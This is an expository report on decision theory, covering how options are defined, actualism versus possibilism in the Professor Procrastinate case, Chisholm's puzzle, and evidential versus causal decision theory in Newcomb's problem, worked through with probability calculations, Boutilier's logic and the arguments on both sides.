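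Suppose moving left is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but if the robot tries to move left and fails, it drops its tray and loses 60. If we describe its option as "move left", the option is worth 10, because that description leaves out the risk of failure, which the robot needs to consider. If we describe the option as "send the command", which succeeds 80% of the time, it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so the robot should stay put.

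An option should therefore not include anything the agent is unsure of. Someone who finds a berry that may be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry has the option of eating the berry, but not of eating a blueberry, even if it is one. Switching between evidential and causal decision theory doesn't help, because both treat eating a blueberry as carrying no risk of tutsan poisoning. Schwarz made the same point about raising his arms. Nobody who raises their arms is paralysed, so if "raise my arms" were an option, the wish not to be paralysed would count as a reason to raise them.

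A natural response is that agents choose only what to decide or try. Schwarz thought this was on the right track but saw two problems. First, people can be unsure what they have decided, or whether they have the willpower to decide it. Second, descriptions of what someone decides or tries are too coarse. In an example he took from Jeffrey, an experienced marksman adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle, selecting one of thousands of slightly different postures. "I decide to shoot at the target" fits all of them, and the marksman couldn't describe the one he chose precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones.

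Jeffrey suggested treating an option as a gamble, such as moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. This takes the risk into account but doesn't explain where the probabilities come from. If the robot hears that the floor is probably wet, the probabilities change, perhaps to 0.5 each, and the robot has to be able to work out the new ones.

Schwarz proposed giving each command a separate label in the agent's system of beliefs. The label doesn't describe the command or its effects. The agent learns from experience what tends to happen after it chooses each label, and under what conditions. When it chooses a label, it becomes certain only of that label and assigns probabilities to everything else, including whether it will move. Designers of artificial agents already represent options in roughly this way.

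If Schwarz is right, the robot in the office doesn't strictly control whether there is tea. It controls which commands it sends, and tea is a likely effect of some of them. Similarly, the robot can influence whether it moves left but can't control it, because no command will move it left if a wall is in the way. Schwarz thought that ordinary descriptions such as "make tea" usually do little harm. They are good enough unless the possibility of failure affects which option is best, as it does for the robot with the tray.

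Another problem arises if the agent may be unable even to make the decision. Schwarz imagined a demon that monitors someone's brain and strikes them down when it detects that they are about to decide to turn left. He was inclined to restrict decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions, but acknowledged that this sets possible counterexamples aside without answering them.

### Facts that another agent controls

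A fact that one agent can change may be fixed for another. *Distribution of Goals Addressed to a Group of Agents* (Cholvy and Garion, 2003) extended Boutilier's scheme to groups, using the example of agents finishing a door.

Cholvy and Garion began by revising Boutilier's definition of control. In Boutilier's logic, an agent that can make an atom true can also make it false, so an agent that can sand a door can also "unsand" it. They listed separately what an agent can make true and what it can make false. Suppose the door should be lacquered if it is sanded and unlacquered if it isn't, and somebody has already sanded it. By Boutilier's definition, the agent sets aside its belief that the door is sanded and is left with the unhelpful goal that the door should be lacquered if and only if it is sanded. By Cholvy and Garion's definition, the agent can't undo the sanding, so it keeps the belief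 and its goal is to lacquer the door.

Now suppose there are two agents. The owner wants the door to have lacquer and no wallpaper if it is sanded, and wallpaper and no lacquer if it isn't. The door is currently unsanded and has neither. One agent can apply or remove lacquer. The other can sand the door and put up or take down wallpaper. Together they can achieve either result the owner wants, so the group's goal is to have lacquer or wallpaper but not both. But this doesn't give either agent a goal of its own. The agent with the lacquer can't tell whether to use it without knowing whether the other agent will sand the door.

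Cholvy and Garion's solution lets agents make commitments and holds these fixed when deriving each agent's goals. If the second agent commits to not sanding the door, its goal is to put up wallpaper, and the first agent's goal is to leave the lacquer off. If the second agent commits to sanding, the first agent's goal is to apply lacquer. If the second commits to sanding and the first commits to not using lacquer, they can't give the owner either result, and at least one of them has to reconsider. The method detects such conflicts but doesn't resolve them. It also assumes that all the agents have the same beliefs and that a central authority knows what each can do and has committed to do.

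The method holds every agent's commitments fixed, including those of the agent whose goals are in question. If that agent has committed to sanding the door, sanding automatically becomes one of its goals, just as "low" became a goal when the belief about the thermostat was held fixed. This is harmless if the commitment was a good one, but more troubling if the agent is holding fixed a bad choice that it could still reverse.

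### The agent's own later conduct

*Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) gives the best-known version of this problem. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. The best thing he can do is accept and write the review. The next best is to decline, so that someone less suitable writes it. The worst is to accept and not write it. He is able to write the review, but he knows that if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never finish. Suppose the three outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0.

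Both sides of the dispute can agree about what Procrastinate is able to do. PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* counts a later act as possible if some available schedule of intentions would lead the agent to perform it. Procrastinate has such a schedule, because he would write the review if he accepted today, intended tomorrow to start writing, and kept to that intention. The two sides disagree about whether, when he answers the invitation, he should take it as given that he won't write the review.

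*Actualists* judge each act by what would actually happen if the agent performed it. Procrastinate's accepting would lead to a result worth 0 and his declining to one worth 5, so they say he ought to decline. *Possibilists* hold that an agent ought to do whatever belongs to the best course of action open to them over the rest of their life. Procrastinate's best course is to accept and write the review, which is worth 10, so on their view he ought to accept.

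Boutilier's logic gives either answer, depending on whether "he writes the review" is on the list of things Procrastinate controls. If it is, he sets aside his belief that he won't write it, and his CK-goals are to accept and to write. If it isn't, he keeps the belief, and his only good option is to decline. Causal networks leave the same choice open. In *A Calculus of Pragmatic Obligation*, Pearl explained that decision analysts usually assume the agent will make the best available choice at every later step, which makes accepting worth 10. Pearl himself allowed the agent's predictions to include its later acts, which makes accepting worth 0. He observed that when we tell someone to get some food, we assume they won't leave it to rot in the car. We can't similarly assume that Procrastinate will write the review if he accepts.

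Possibilists face the objection that an agent who follows their advice may bring about the worst outcome. If Procrastinate accepts because he ought to, he will get 0 when he could have had 5. The advice would be the same if a missed review were worth −1,000 instead of 0, because possibilists look only at the best course of action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), they reply by distinguishing two obligations: Procrastinate ought, unconditionally, to accept, but given that he won't write the review, he ought to decline. However, he already knows he won't write it, and he still has to send the editor an answer.

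Critics also point out that a friend who knew Procrastinate's habits would tell him to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman replied that the best advice is sometimes false. Suppose a contrary child always does the opposite of what we tell him, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right. He ought to turn right, but we shouldn't tell him to. This explains why a friend might have good reason to give Procrastinate false advice, but it is less help to Procrastinate himself, who is trying to work out the true answer and act on it.

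The same difficulty arises when only the agent's own interests are at stake. Christopher Woodard described a nervous flyer who would be best off buying a plane ticket and flying, but who wouldn't board if she bought one. It seems foolish for her to waste money on the ticket. Michael Zimmerman answered that possibilists can treat the two cases alike, because what matters in both is what the agent controls. This position is consistent, but it commits them to saying she ought to buy the ticket.

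Critics most often object that actualism excuses people too easily. Under actualism, a diligent colleague with the same ability and free time as Procrastinate ought to accept the invitation, but Procrastinate has no such duty, solely because of his bad habit.

Actualism can also produce obligations that nobody could fulfil together. Accepting and writing the review is worth more than declining, so Procrastinate ought to accept and write. But declining is worth more than what would happen if he accepted, so he also ought to decline. Jackson and Pargetter agreed that no ethical theory should make it impossible for someone to do everything they ought, and denied that theirs did. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a post that quotes their reply, explains that Procrastinate ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it,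 it would be false that he ought to have declined, so he could do everything he ought to do by accepting and writing.

One objection to their reply is that it implies that, as things stand, Procrastinate ought to accept and write, yet it isn't the case that he ought to accept, even though he can't do both without accepting. Most people would expect an obligation to do two things to include an obligation to do each of them. Holly Goldman and Jordan Howard Sobel, who developed the first versions of actualism in 1976, designed their theories to avoid obligations that conflict in this way.

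Several philosophers have looked for a position in between. *Securitists*, such as Douglas Portmore, count something as an option only if the agent can ensure it by what they intend now. If Procrastinate would write the review after firmly resolving today to do so, then accepting and writing is an option for him, and he ought to accept. If he would fail to write it whatever he resolved today, then accepting and writing isn't an option, and he ought to decline. This view doesn't excuse people who only need to make up their minds, but it still excuses those whose bad habits would defeat any resolution, and they may be the people who least deserve it.

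Erik Carlson defended a view closer to possibilism. It implies that Procrastinate ought to accept and write, taken as a whole, but that accepting has no moral status by itself. He therefore has no obligation to accept, which would lead to the worst outcome. The drawback is that Carlson's view doesn't settle how he should answer the editor, who has asked only whether he accepts.

Hybrid theorists distinguish two senses of "ought" and say that Procrastinate ought to accept in one sense and decline in the other. This preserves what people find plausible on each side, but he can send only one answer and still needs to know which sense should decide it.

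All these views are usually stated assuming there is a fact about what Procrastinate would do. *Probabilism* offers an alternative for people who think freedom requires an open future. In a simple calculation, if he would write the review with probability p, accepting is worth 10p, which is more than the 5 from declining only if p is greater than 0.5. The complaint about excuses then still applies in a milder form, because he can escape the duty to accept by becoming a little less reliable.

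Pearl's rule about descendants gives some support to the securitists. Today's reply should depend on what today's decision can change. If no resolution Procrastinate could form today would get the review written, he should treat his failure as fixed and decline. This applies only to today's choice. If he accepts anyway, it will be up to him tomorrow whether he writes, and he will have no excuse for not doing so. The possibilists are right that he could do better, which is a reason to criticise him, but it doesn't make accepting a good idea.

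### Arabella's ticket

The case of Arabella, who ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother but doesn't, has the same structure. Logicians know it as a version of Chisholm's puzzle, which Roderick Chisholm published in 1963.

Two ways of working out whether she ought to call ahead lead to opposite conclusions. She ought to buy the ticket, and if she buys it she ought to call, so it seems that she ought to call. Logicians call this step *deontic detachment*. But she doesn't buy the ticket, and if she doesn't buy it she ought not to call, so it also seems that she ought not to call. This step is *factual detachment*. Boutilier noted that no extension of standard deontic logic can have both principles as theorems. His own logic has only deontic detachment, and he reached the second conclusion by looking at the best situations in which she has no ticket.

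If she has to decide this morning whether to call, and the ticket office opens in the afternoon, her possible outcomes match Procrastinate's.

| Value | Professor Procrastinate | Arabella |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | accepts and writes the review | calls and buys the ticket |
| 5 | declines | doesn't call and doesn't buy |
| 0 | accepts and doesn't write it | calls and doesn't buy |

(She could also buy the ticket without calling, which is worse than doing both. The puzzle doesn't settle how it compares with the rest.)

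If the ticket office has closed for good, Arabella can't change the fact that she has no ticket, and she ought not to call. If she can still buy the ticket and would do so, she ought to call and then buy it. Possibilists and actualists disagree about the case where she can buy the ticket but knows she won't. A possibilist would say she ought to call because calling is part of the best course of action open to her. An actualist would say she ought not to, because if she called, her grandmother would expect a visit that never came.

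Cholvy and Garion mention that they earlier adapted Boutilier's logic to puzzles of this kind by introducing variables that are "controllable and fixed", meaning that the agent could change them but has decided not to. If we treat the ticket this way, Arabella ought not to call. But we should treat it as fixed only when deciding whether she should call. If we also did so when deciding whether she should buy the ticket, "no ticket" would become one of her goals, as "low" did for the robot. Arabella still ought to buy the ticket, and if she changes her mind before the train leaves, she ought to call her grandmother as well.

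## Where do conditioning and counterfactual change disagree?

Professor Procrastinate's reply to the editor affects whether the book gets a good review. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice doesn't affect the most important fact, whether the opaque box contains the million dollars, but is very good evidence about it.

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, according to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast which it will do, and put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing or left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. In Nozick's version, the predictor has never been wrong about this agent's choices, as far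 as the agent knows, and has often been right about similar people facing the same boxes. The agent knows all this, and we can suppose it only wants as much money as possible.

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the opaque box contains. But anyone who heard that the agent had taken only the opaque box would expect it to have won $1 million.

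### Conditioning on the choice

An agent that uses EDT conditions on each act in turn. Jeffrey's formula for the value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A ∧ S)

The sum runs over a list of states S, exactly one of which is true, and V(A ∧ S) is the value of performing A in state S. Suppose the predictor is right with probability 0.99, whichever choice the agent makes. The probability that the million is there is then 0.99 conditional on one-boxing and 0.01 conditional on two-boxing. If utility is proportional to money:

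- One box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes are worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So the agent takes one box, and it would do the same with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is p, the expected payoff is $1,000,000p for one box and $1,001,000 − $1,000,000p for both. One box has the higher expected payoff whenever p is greater than 0.5005.

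Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave a more general condition. Let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The agent has two estimates of the predictor's reliability, one given that the agent one-boxes and one given that it two-boxes. Under EDT, one-boxing is better whenever the average of these estimates is greater than (1 + r)/2, which is 0.5005 here.

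Since only the average counts, the predictor can be wrong about nearly everyone who takes both boxes. Suppose it almost always predicts one-boxing, so that it correctly predicts 95 per cent of one-boxers but only 6 per cent of two-boxers. Its average accuracy is 0.505. The expected value of taking one box is $950,000, and that of taking both is 0.94 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $941,000, so an agent that uses EDT still takes one. It does so whenever the probability of the million is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, because the visible box contains a thousandth of the million.

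### Holding the contents fixed

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, began from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. Write A □→ O for the counterfactual "if the agent performed A, the outcome would be O". Their formula weights each outcome by the probability of such a counterfactual:

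U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

The choice doesn't affect the contents of the opaque box. So "if I took one box, I would get $1,000,000" is true if the million is there and false if it isn't, at least on a reading of the counterfactual that keeps the past prediction as it was. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is there:

- One box is worth $1,000,000q.
- Both boxes are worth $1,001,000q + $1,000(1 − q) = $1,000,000q + $1,000.

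Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of q, so an agent that uses CDT can choose without knowing what q is.

The agent's value of q depends on what it expects itself to do. If it is 90 per cent sure that it will take one box, q is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, and CDT values one-boxing at $892,000 and two-boxing at $893,000. If it is 90 per cent sure that it will take both, q is 0.108, and the values are $108,000 and $109,000. The agent's forecast of its own choice changes both CDT values by the same amount but does not affect the EDT values.

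Gibbard and Harper's formula works only if there is always a fact about what would happen. Gallow illustrates this in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* with a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you bought it, you would lose either $99 or $100. But if it is indeterminate how the coin would land, neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true, so both have probability zero. The formula then values the bet at zero, the same as refusing it.

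Lewis avoided this problem in 1981 by using *dependency hypotheses*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each of these describes in full which of the things that matter to the agent are causally affected by what it does now, and how. If K stands for such a hypothesis, the value of an act is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A ∧ K)

A hypothesis may specify chances instead of definite outcomes. If you are sure that the coin would have an even chance of landing heads, taking the bet is worth −$99.50, and you should refuse it.

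Suppose the student deciding whether to study considers three hypotheses. He assigns probability 0.4 to the hypothesis that he would pass whether he studied or not, 0.5 to the hypothesis that he would pass only if he studied, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that he would fail either way. As before, passing is worth 100 and studying costs 10. By Lewis's formula, studying is worth 0.4 × 90 + 0.5 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, and not studying is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40. Gibbard and Harper's formula gives the same figures, because the probability that he would pass if he studied is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9.

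In Newcomb's problem, the only two hypotheses to consider are that the million is in the box whatever the agent does, which has probability q, and that the box is empty whatever the agent does, which has probability 1 − q. Lewis's formula therefore leads to the same calculation as Gibbard and Harper's.

One can also write CDT with interventions. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, used a causal network with arrows from a hidden state S to the agent's act A, and from both of these to the outcome O. The probabilities for EDT and CDT are then:

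- P(O | A) = Σ P(O | S, A) × P(S | A) for EDT
- P(O | do(A)) = Σ P(O | S, A) × P(S) for CDT

The formulas differ only in the last term. Conditioning on the act changes the agent's probability for the hidden state, whereas intervening on the act cuts the arrow from the state to the act and so leaves that probability unchanged.

Gallow lists assumptions under which Gibbard and Harper's formula and Lewis's are equivalent. Each act must have a definite outcome that it would produce, each outcome must settle everything the agent cares about, and each outcome must amount to performing some act in some state. The version with interventions also relies on counterfactuals, which by stipulation hold fixed everything except the choice and what it causally influences.

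Brian Hedden argues that a decision theory based on counterfactuals differs from causal decision theory (CDT) and is better. Gallow replies that nearly all of CDT's founders used counterfactuals, and that even Skyrms, who didn't want to treat them as basic, accepted a counterfactual version of his theory. If Gallow is right, "judge each act by what would happen if you performed it" is a fair summary of CDT, though its supporters disagree about how to interpret "would".

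### Where the probability goes

Another version of CDT, which Sobel and James Joyce developed, makes the contrast with conditioning easy to see. It uses a method called *imaging*. To suppose that the agent takes one box, we go through the possible worlds and move each world's probability to the world that would have been actual if the agent had taken one box there. (If several worlds might have been, we divide the probability among them.)

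Suppose the predictor's accuracy is 0.99 and the agent thinks it equally likely to make either choice.

| World | At the start | After conditioning on one-boxing | After imaging on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box, million | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| one box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| both boxes, million | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| both boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on taking one box deletes the two worlds in which the agent takes both boxes and scales up the probabilities of the other two until they add to 1. This removes the large probability of "both boxes, empty", and most of the remaining probability is on the world with the million. Imaging moves the probability of "both boxes, empty" to "one box, empty", because an agent that faced an empty box and took only that box would have got nothing. Under imaging, the chance that the million is there stays at 0.5, as it was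 before the supposition.

### Which table to use

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes the dispute as one about which states to put in the decision table. EDT and CDT can also use the same formula, weighting each state by its plain probability, if they choose different states. The states have to be independent of the acts, or we end up reasoning like the student who treats his exam result as fixed. EDT requires *probabilistic* independence, meaning that learning which act the agent performs doesn't change the states' probabilities, while CDT requires *causal* independence.

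The table whose columns are "million present" and "million absent" meets the causal requirement but not the probabilistic one. Another table for the same problem uses different columns.

| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

These states are probabilistically independent of the choice, since the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time either way. Weighting the columns by 0.99 and 0.01 gives $990,000 and $11,000, as before, and neither option is better in both columns. But the states aren't causally independent of the choice, because once the prediction is in place, the agent makes it right or wrong by choosing. A supporter of CDT will therefore object that this table repeats the student's mistake, since it treats the accuracy of the prediction as fixed when the agent is about to determine it.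 A supporter of EDT will make the same objection to the original table, since it treats the contents of the box as unrelated to the choice when they are almost perfectly correlated with it.

### When the two theories agree

EDT and CDT can disagree only if an act is evidence about some state that it doesn't affect. They agree about the student because his studying is evidence that he will pass only insofar as it helps him pass.

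Conditioning and counterfactual change don't always disagree when there is correlation without causation. In Newcomb's problem, agents using either EDT or CDT would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were 0.5003. At an accuracy of 0.99, the million is 0.98 more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. That difference is worth $980,000, so both agents would still take both boxes if the visible box contained more than that.

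Most of the story about the predictor is unnecessary. Lewis pointed out that the forecast needn't come before the choice, so long as the choice can't affect it. No one even has to make a forecast, as long as the million depends on some process whose result could have served as a forecast. The clearest example is a simulation. Someone could put a replica of the agent in a replica of its situation and fill the opaque box only if the replica took only that box. The replica could be a copy of the agent or a pattern of bits in a computer, and it could be a fairly poor match. Everitt and colleagues note that someone predicting an artificial agent might have access to its source code.

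The easiest replica to find is another person in the same position, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Lewis's version, each of two prisoners can take $1,000, and each gets $1 million if the other doesn't take the $1,000. For each prisoner, the other's choice serves as the prediction, so Lewis concluded that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

With ordinary prison terms, the agents need to be somewhat more alike. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, each prisoner gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. Suppose you are 80 per cent confident that your partner will choose as you do. You should expect 0.8 × 5 = 4 years conditional on confessing, and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years conditional on staying silent. Under EDT you stay silent, as you would at any confidence above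 two-thirds. Under CDT you confess, because confessing saves you three years if your partner confesses and one year if your partner doesn't.

### Newcomb's problem in Boutilier's logic

The same disagreement appears in Boutilier's logic, even though it contains no probabilities. The derivation below is original to this report but uses only his definitions.

Let B be "the agent takes one box" and M "the million is there". The agent controls B but not M. From best to worst, it ranks the four possible worlds like this:

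1. It takes both boxes and the million is there ($1,001,000).
2. It takes one box and the million is there ($1,000,000).
3. It takes both boxes and the opaque box is empty ($1,000).
4. It takes one box and the opaque box is empty ($0).

The knowledge base contains a single belief, B ↔ M (B holds exactly when M does), which means that the predictor is right. No defaults add to it. Only two worlds fit this belief, the ones at levels 2 and 3. The better one is at level 2, where the agent takes one box, so taking one box is an ideal goal.

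To find out what the agent should do when it takes account of its control, we have to remove from Cl(KB) whatever it can influence. If the million is there, the agent makes B ↔ M true by taking one box and false by taking both. If the million isn't there, it makes B ↔ M true by taking both and false by taking one. So B ↔ M is controllable, for the same reason that "the thermostat is high exactly when it rains" is controllable, and the agent must set it aside. (A general proposition in Boutilier's 1994 paper classifies biconditionals differently, but this result follows directly from his definition of control.)

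The agent can also influence the two weaker beliefs that follow from B ↔ M. If the box is empty, taking one box falsifies "if I take one box, the million is there." If the box is full, taking both falsifies "if the million is there, I take one box." UI(KB) then contains only logical truths, so the agent has to consider all four worlds again.

UI(KB) doesn't determine whether the million is there, so we need the strategies for incomplete knowledge. Taking one box leads to level 2 at best and level 4 at worst, while taking both leads to level 1 at best and level 3 at worst. So an optimistic agent and a cautious agent will both adopt the goal of taking two boxes. The same holds whenever one act is better in every state, because that act has both the better best outcome and the better worst outcome.

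The result is the same if the agent believes only that the predictor is normally right. B ↔ M is then a default instead of a certainty, but it still belongs to Cl(KB), and the agent can still influence it.

Two-boxing is still a CK-goal if the agent already believes something about what it will do. Suppose it believes that it will take one box. It first concludes that the million is there, as the robot concluded from the thermostat setting that the owner wanted a warm office. It then drops its belief about its own choice, along with the correlation, but keeps its belief about the million because it can't influence whether the million is there. The best world with the million in it is the one where the agent takes both boxes, so two-boxing becomes a CK-goal. An agent that expects to take both boxes concludes that the opaque box is empty, and two-boxing is again its CK-goal.

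To get the evidential answer, we would have to let the agent drop its belief about B, keep B ↔ M, and then suppose each choice in turn. If it supposes it takes one box, B ↔ M implies the million is there, which puts it at level 2. If it supposes it takes both, B ↔ M implies the box is empty, which puts it at level 3. So it takes one box. This is the procedure in Boutilier's footnote on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

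"Set aside your beliefs about what you control" can therefore mean two things. One is to set aside the present or expected values of the controllable facts, such as "the thermostat is low" or "I will take both boxes". Supporters of EDT and CDT agree that an agent should do this. The other is to set aside the correlations between those facts and the ones outside the agent's control, and they disagree about this. The low thermostat example is a good reason to drop the values, but it doesn't show that an agent should drop the correlations.

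### A heater with the same structure

Boutilier's definition gives the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, but it is not a general statement of CDT. To see the difference, suppose the robot controls the thermostat setting but not the temperature, and believes that the office is warm exactly when the thermostat is high. The owner strongly prefers a warm office and slightly prefers a low setting, to save on the bill. The owner therefore ranks the worlds, from best to worst, as "warm, low", "warm, high", "cold, low" and "cold, high".

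This ranking is the same as in Newcomb's problem, with warmth in place of the million and the high setting in place of taking one box. The robot's belief also has the same form, so the same derivation applies. The robot ignores the correlation between the setting and the temperature, considers all four worlds, and concludes under either strategy that the thermostat should be low, so the owner arrives to a cold office.

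| | Newcomb's problem | The heater |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | take one box | turn the thermostat up |
| CDT | take both boxes | turn the thermostat up |
| Boutilier's definition | take both boxes | leave the thermostat low |

Boutilier assumed that each act changes only one atom, which excludes cases like the heater, so the example is not a fair objection to his logic as he intended it. But it shows that his definition of control leaves out whether changing the act would also change the uncontrollable atoms. Under the definition, an agent controls a correlation if changing its act would make the correlation false with every uncontrollable atom held the same. The agent in front of the boxes could do this, since the contents will stay as they are whatever it takes, but the robot couldn't, because the office won't stay cold with the heating on.

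Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* proposes a rule that treats the two cases differently. He thinks Newcomb cases support CDT but some other examples support EDT, and he wants an account that gets all of them right. His rule is to judge an option by how probable a good outcome is in worlds where the agent takes it and the facts that its decision doesn't causally affect are as they actually are. The contents of the opaque box are among those facts, but the temperature of the office isn't. To apply such a rule, the robot would need to know that the thermostat heats the office, and it can't get that from the belief that the thermostat and the temperature go together.

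## Which answer to Newcomb's problem has the better case?

Agents using EDT and CDT both turn up the heater, so a case like that can't decide between the two theories, and philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem directly. Neither side's arguments are decisive, because each side relies on a premise that the other rejects. The case for taking both boxes is still somewhat stronger, because its best argument starts from a judgement that supporters of EDT share, while the main argument for taking one box counts against EDT in other cases.

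### Dominance and its condition

The simplest argument for taking both boxes is that doing so pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Decision theorists say that one option *dominates* another when it is better in every state.

Leonard Savage stated a related idea in 1954, the *sure-thing principle*, by which someone who would perform an act if they learned that an event will happen, and would also perform it if they learned that it won't, should perform it even when they don't know whether it will happen. His example was a businessman considering whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and would also buy if he knew the Democrat would lose, so he decides to buy.

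Reasoning of this kind can go badly wrong. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells describe a moviegoer who parks her car and meets an extortionist. If she pays him $10, he will make sure her windshield is intact when she returns, and if she doesn't, he will smash it. She has excellent reason to believe him, and a new windshield costs $1,000.

| | Windshield intact | Windshield broken |
|---|---|---|
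| Pay | −$10 | −$1,010 |
| Refuse | $0 | −$1,000 |

Refusing leaves her $10 better off in both columns, but she should obviously pay. Refusing for that reason would repeat the mistake of the student who treated his exam result as fixed. If she refuses and comes back to broken glass, she can't say that paying would just have left her another $10 poorer, because the glass would be intact if she had paid.

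Savage's businessman would make the same mistake if buying the property could change the election result. Jeffrey and later Pearl pointed out that the sure-thing principle is valid only if the act doesn't affect the probability of the event. This condition can mean causal or probabilistic independence, as with the states in a decision table. The contents of the opaque box are causally but not probabilistically independent of the choice, so the principle supports taking both boxes only if the causal condition is the right one.

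Spencer and Wells say that a state S meets the causal condition if the agent knows, for every available act A, that S is true if and only if S would be true if the agent performed A. The presence of the million meets this condition, but the intact windshield does not. When every state meets it, the dominant option is certain to lead to a better result than the alternative would have.

A supporter of EDT accepts all the figures in Newcomb's table but denies that causal independence is enough to justify dominance reasoning. The moviegoer's case can't settle this, because paying both protects her windshield and is evidence that it will be intact, so the case lacks evidential independence as well as causal independence. To find out which condition matters, we would need a case that meets only one of them, and an agent facing a dominance argument there would be back in something like Newcomb's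 problem. The dominance argument therefore can't resolve the disagreement on its own, since it assumes that causal independence is enough.

Spencer and Wells argue for taking both boxes but think that even the causal version of dominance has exceptions. In one case they build on, a firefighter has worked out the expected value of entering a building by each of three doors, but loses her notes. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the other two scored 10 and 0, but not which was which. She should use the middle door, even though she knows that another door has a higher expected value. That value can't guide her because she doesn't know which door has it. The agent in Newcomb's problem knows which option would leave it with more money, so the higher value can guide its choice. Spencer and Wells therefore base their argument for two-boxing on the connection between rational choice,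 guidance and the value an option would actually have.

### An informed friend

Suppose a friend has looked inside the opaque box and wants the agent to be as rich as possible. Whether she saw the million or nothing, she would advise taking both boxes. The agent doesn't need to hear from her, because it already knows what she would say.

In *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, Schwarz finds this argument persuasive. He bases it on the principle that if you prefer A to B given each possible answer to some question, you should prefer A to B without knowing the answer.

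The friend's view is a stronger objection to EDT than dominance is, because an EDT agent would agree with her if it had her information. If it could see whether the million was there, its choice would no longer be evidence about that, so it would take both boxes either way. It takes one box only because it can't see inside, although it knows that it would change its mind whatever it saw.

This means the agent can't carry out some of its plans. Suppose it must register a choice, then hears what is in the opaque box, and may then switch for a small fee. The plan it likes best is to register one box and stick with it, but whatever it hears, it will pay to switch to taking both.

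Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects the principle and has offered a counterexample. You are about to fight in a battle, and can spend your money on armour, which would greatly improve your chance of surviving, or on drink. You should buy the armour. Now suppose a time traveller could tell you whether you will survive. If she says you will die, armour is a waste of money, and if she says you will live, you don't need it. You would prefer the drink after hearing either answer, but it would be foolish to go without armour before hearing one.

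Schwarz doesn't think the time traveller's news would have this effect. If you learn that you will die and decide against the armour, you should expect to die in an attack that the armour might well have stopped, and that gives you little reason to be content with your decision. He also suspects that people will divide over this case much as they do over Newcomb's problem, and that it will therefore convince only those who already favour taking one box.

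One could also restrict the principle to questions about things the agent can't affect. That would exclude survival, which depends partly on the armour, but would still cover the contents of the box. Supporters of EDT will ask why influence should be the test, as they did about dominance. But they have to explain why an agent should ignore advice that it knows it would accept if it knew more.

### Paying not to look

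Critics of EDT say that it leads agents to manage the news, meaning that they try to get good evidence about the world instead of trying to improve it. Wells shows in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* how much an agent might pay to do this. In his example, the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, and the agent may look inside the opaque box for free before choosing but has to pay a fee to choose without looking.

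An EDT agent knows that if it looks in the opaque box, it will take both boxes whatever it sees. Looking is therefore a sign that the opaque box is empty, and the agent expects to get 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. If it doesn't look, it will take one box and expects to get 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. So it will pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. This conflicts with I. J. Good's theorem that gathering more evidence before a decision is always rational if the cost is negligible.

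Supporters of EDT can reply that evidence may not be worth having when one's response to it is itself bad news. They can add that agents who pay the fee aren't deceiving themselves. If the fee is $700,000, they still leave with $200,000 on average, nearly twice as much as agents who look and take both boxes. So someone who already accepts that an agent should choose the act that is the best news has no new reason to give up EDT, though the size of the fee may surprise them.

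### "Why ain'cha rich?"

That defence relies on the best-known argument for one-boxing. One-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, and everybody can see this in advance. One-boxers argue that if two-boxing were the smart choice, two-boxers would be the ones who end up rich.

The argument is weak if it assumes that agents should choose the option that pays the most on average to those who choose it. Wells points out that agents using EDT maximise this average, so a supporter of CDT will reject the assumption. He thinks one-boxers would do better to argue that the best explanation of why users of EDT end up richer is that they choose more rationally.

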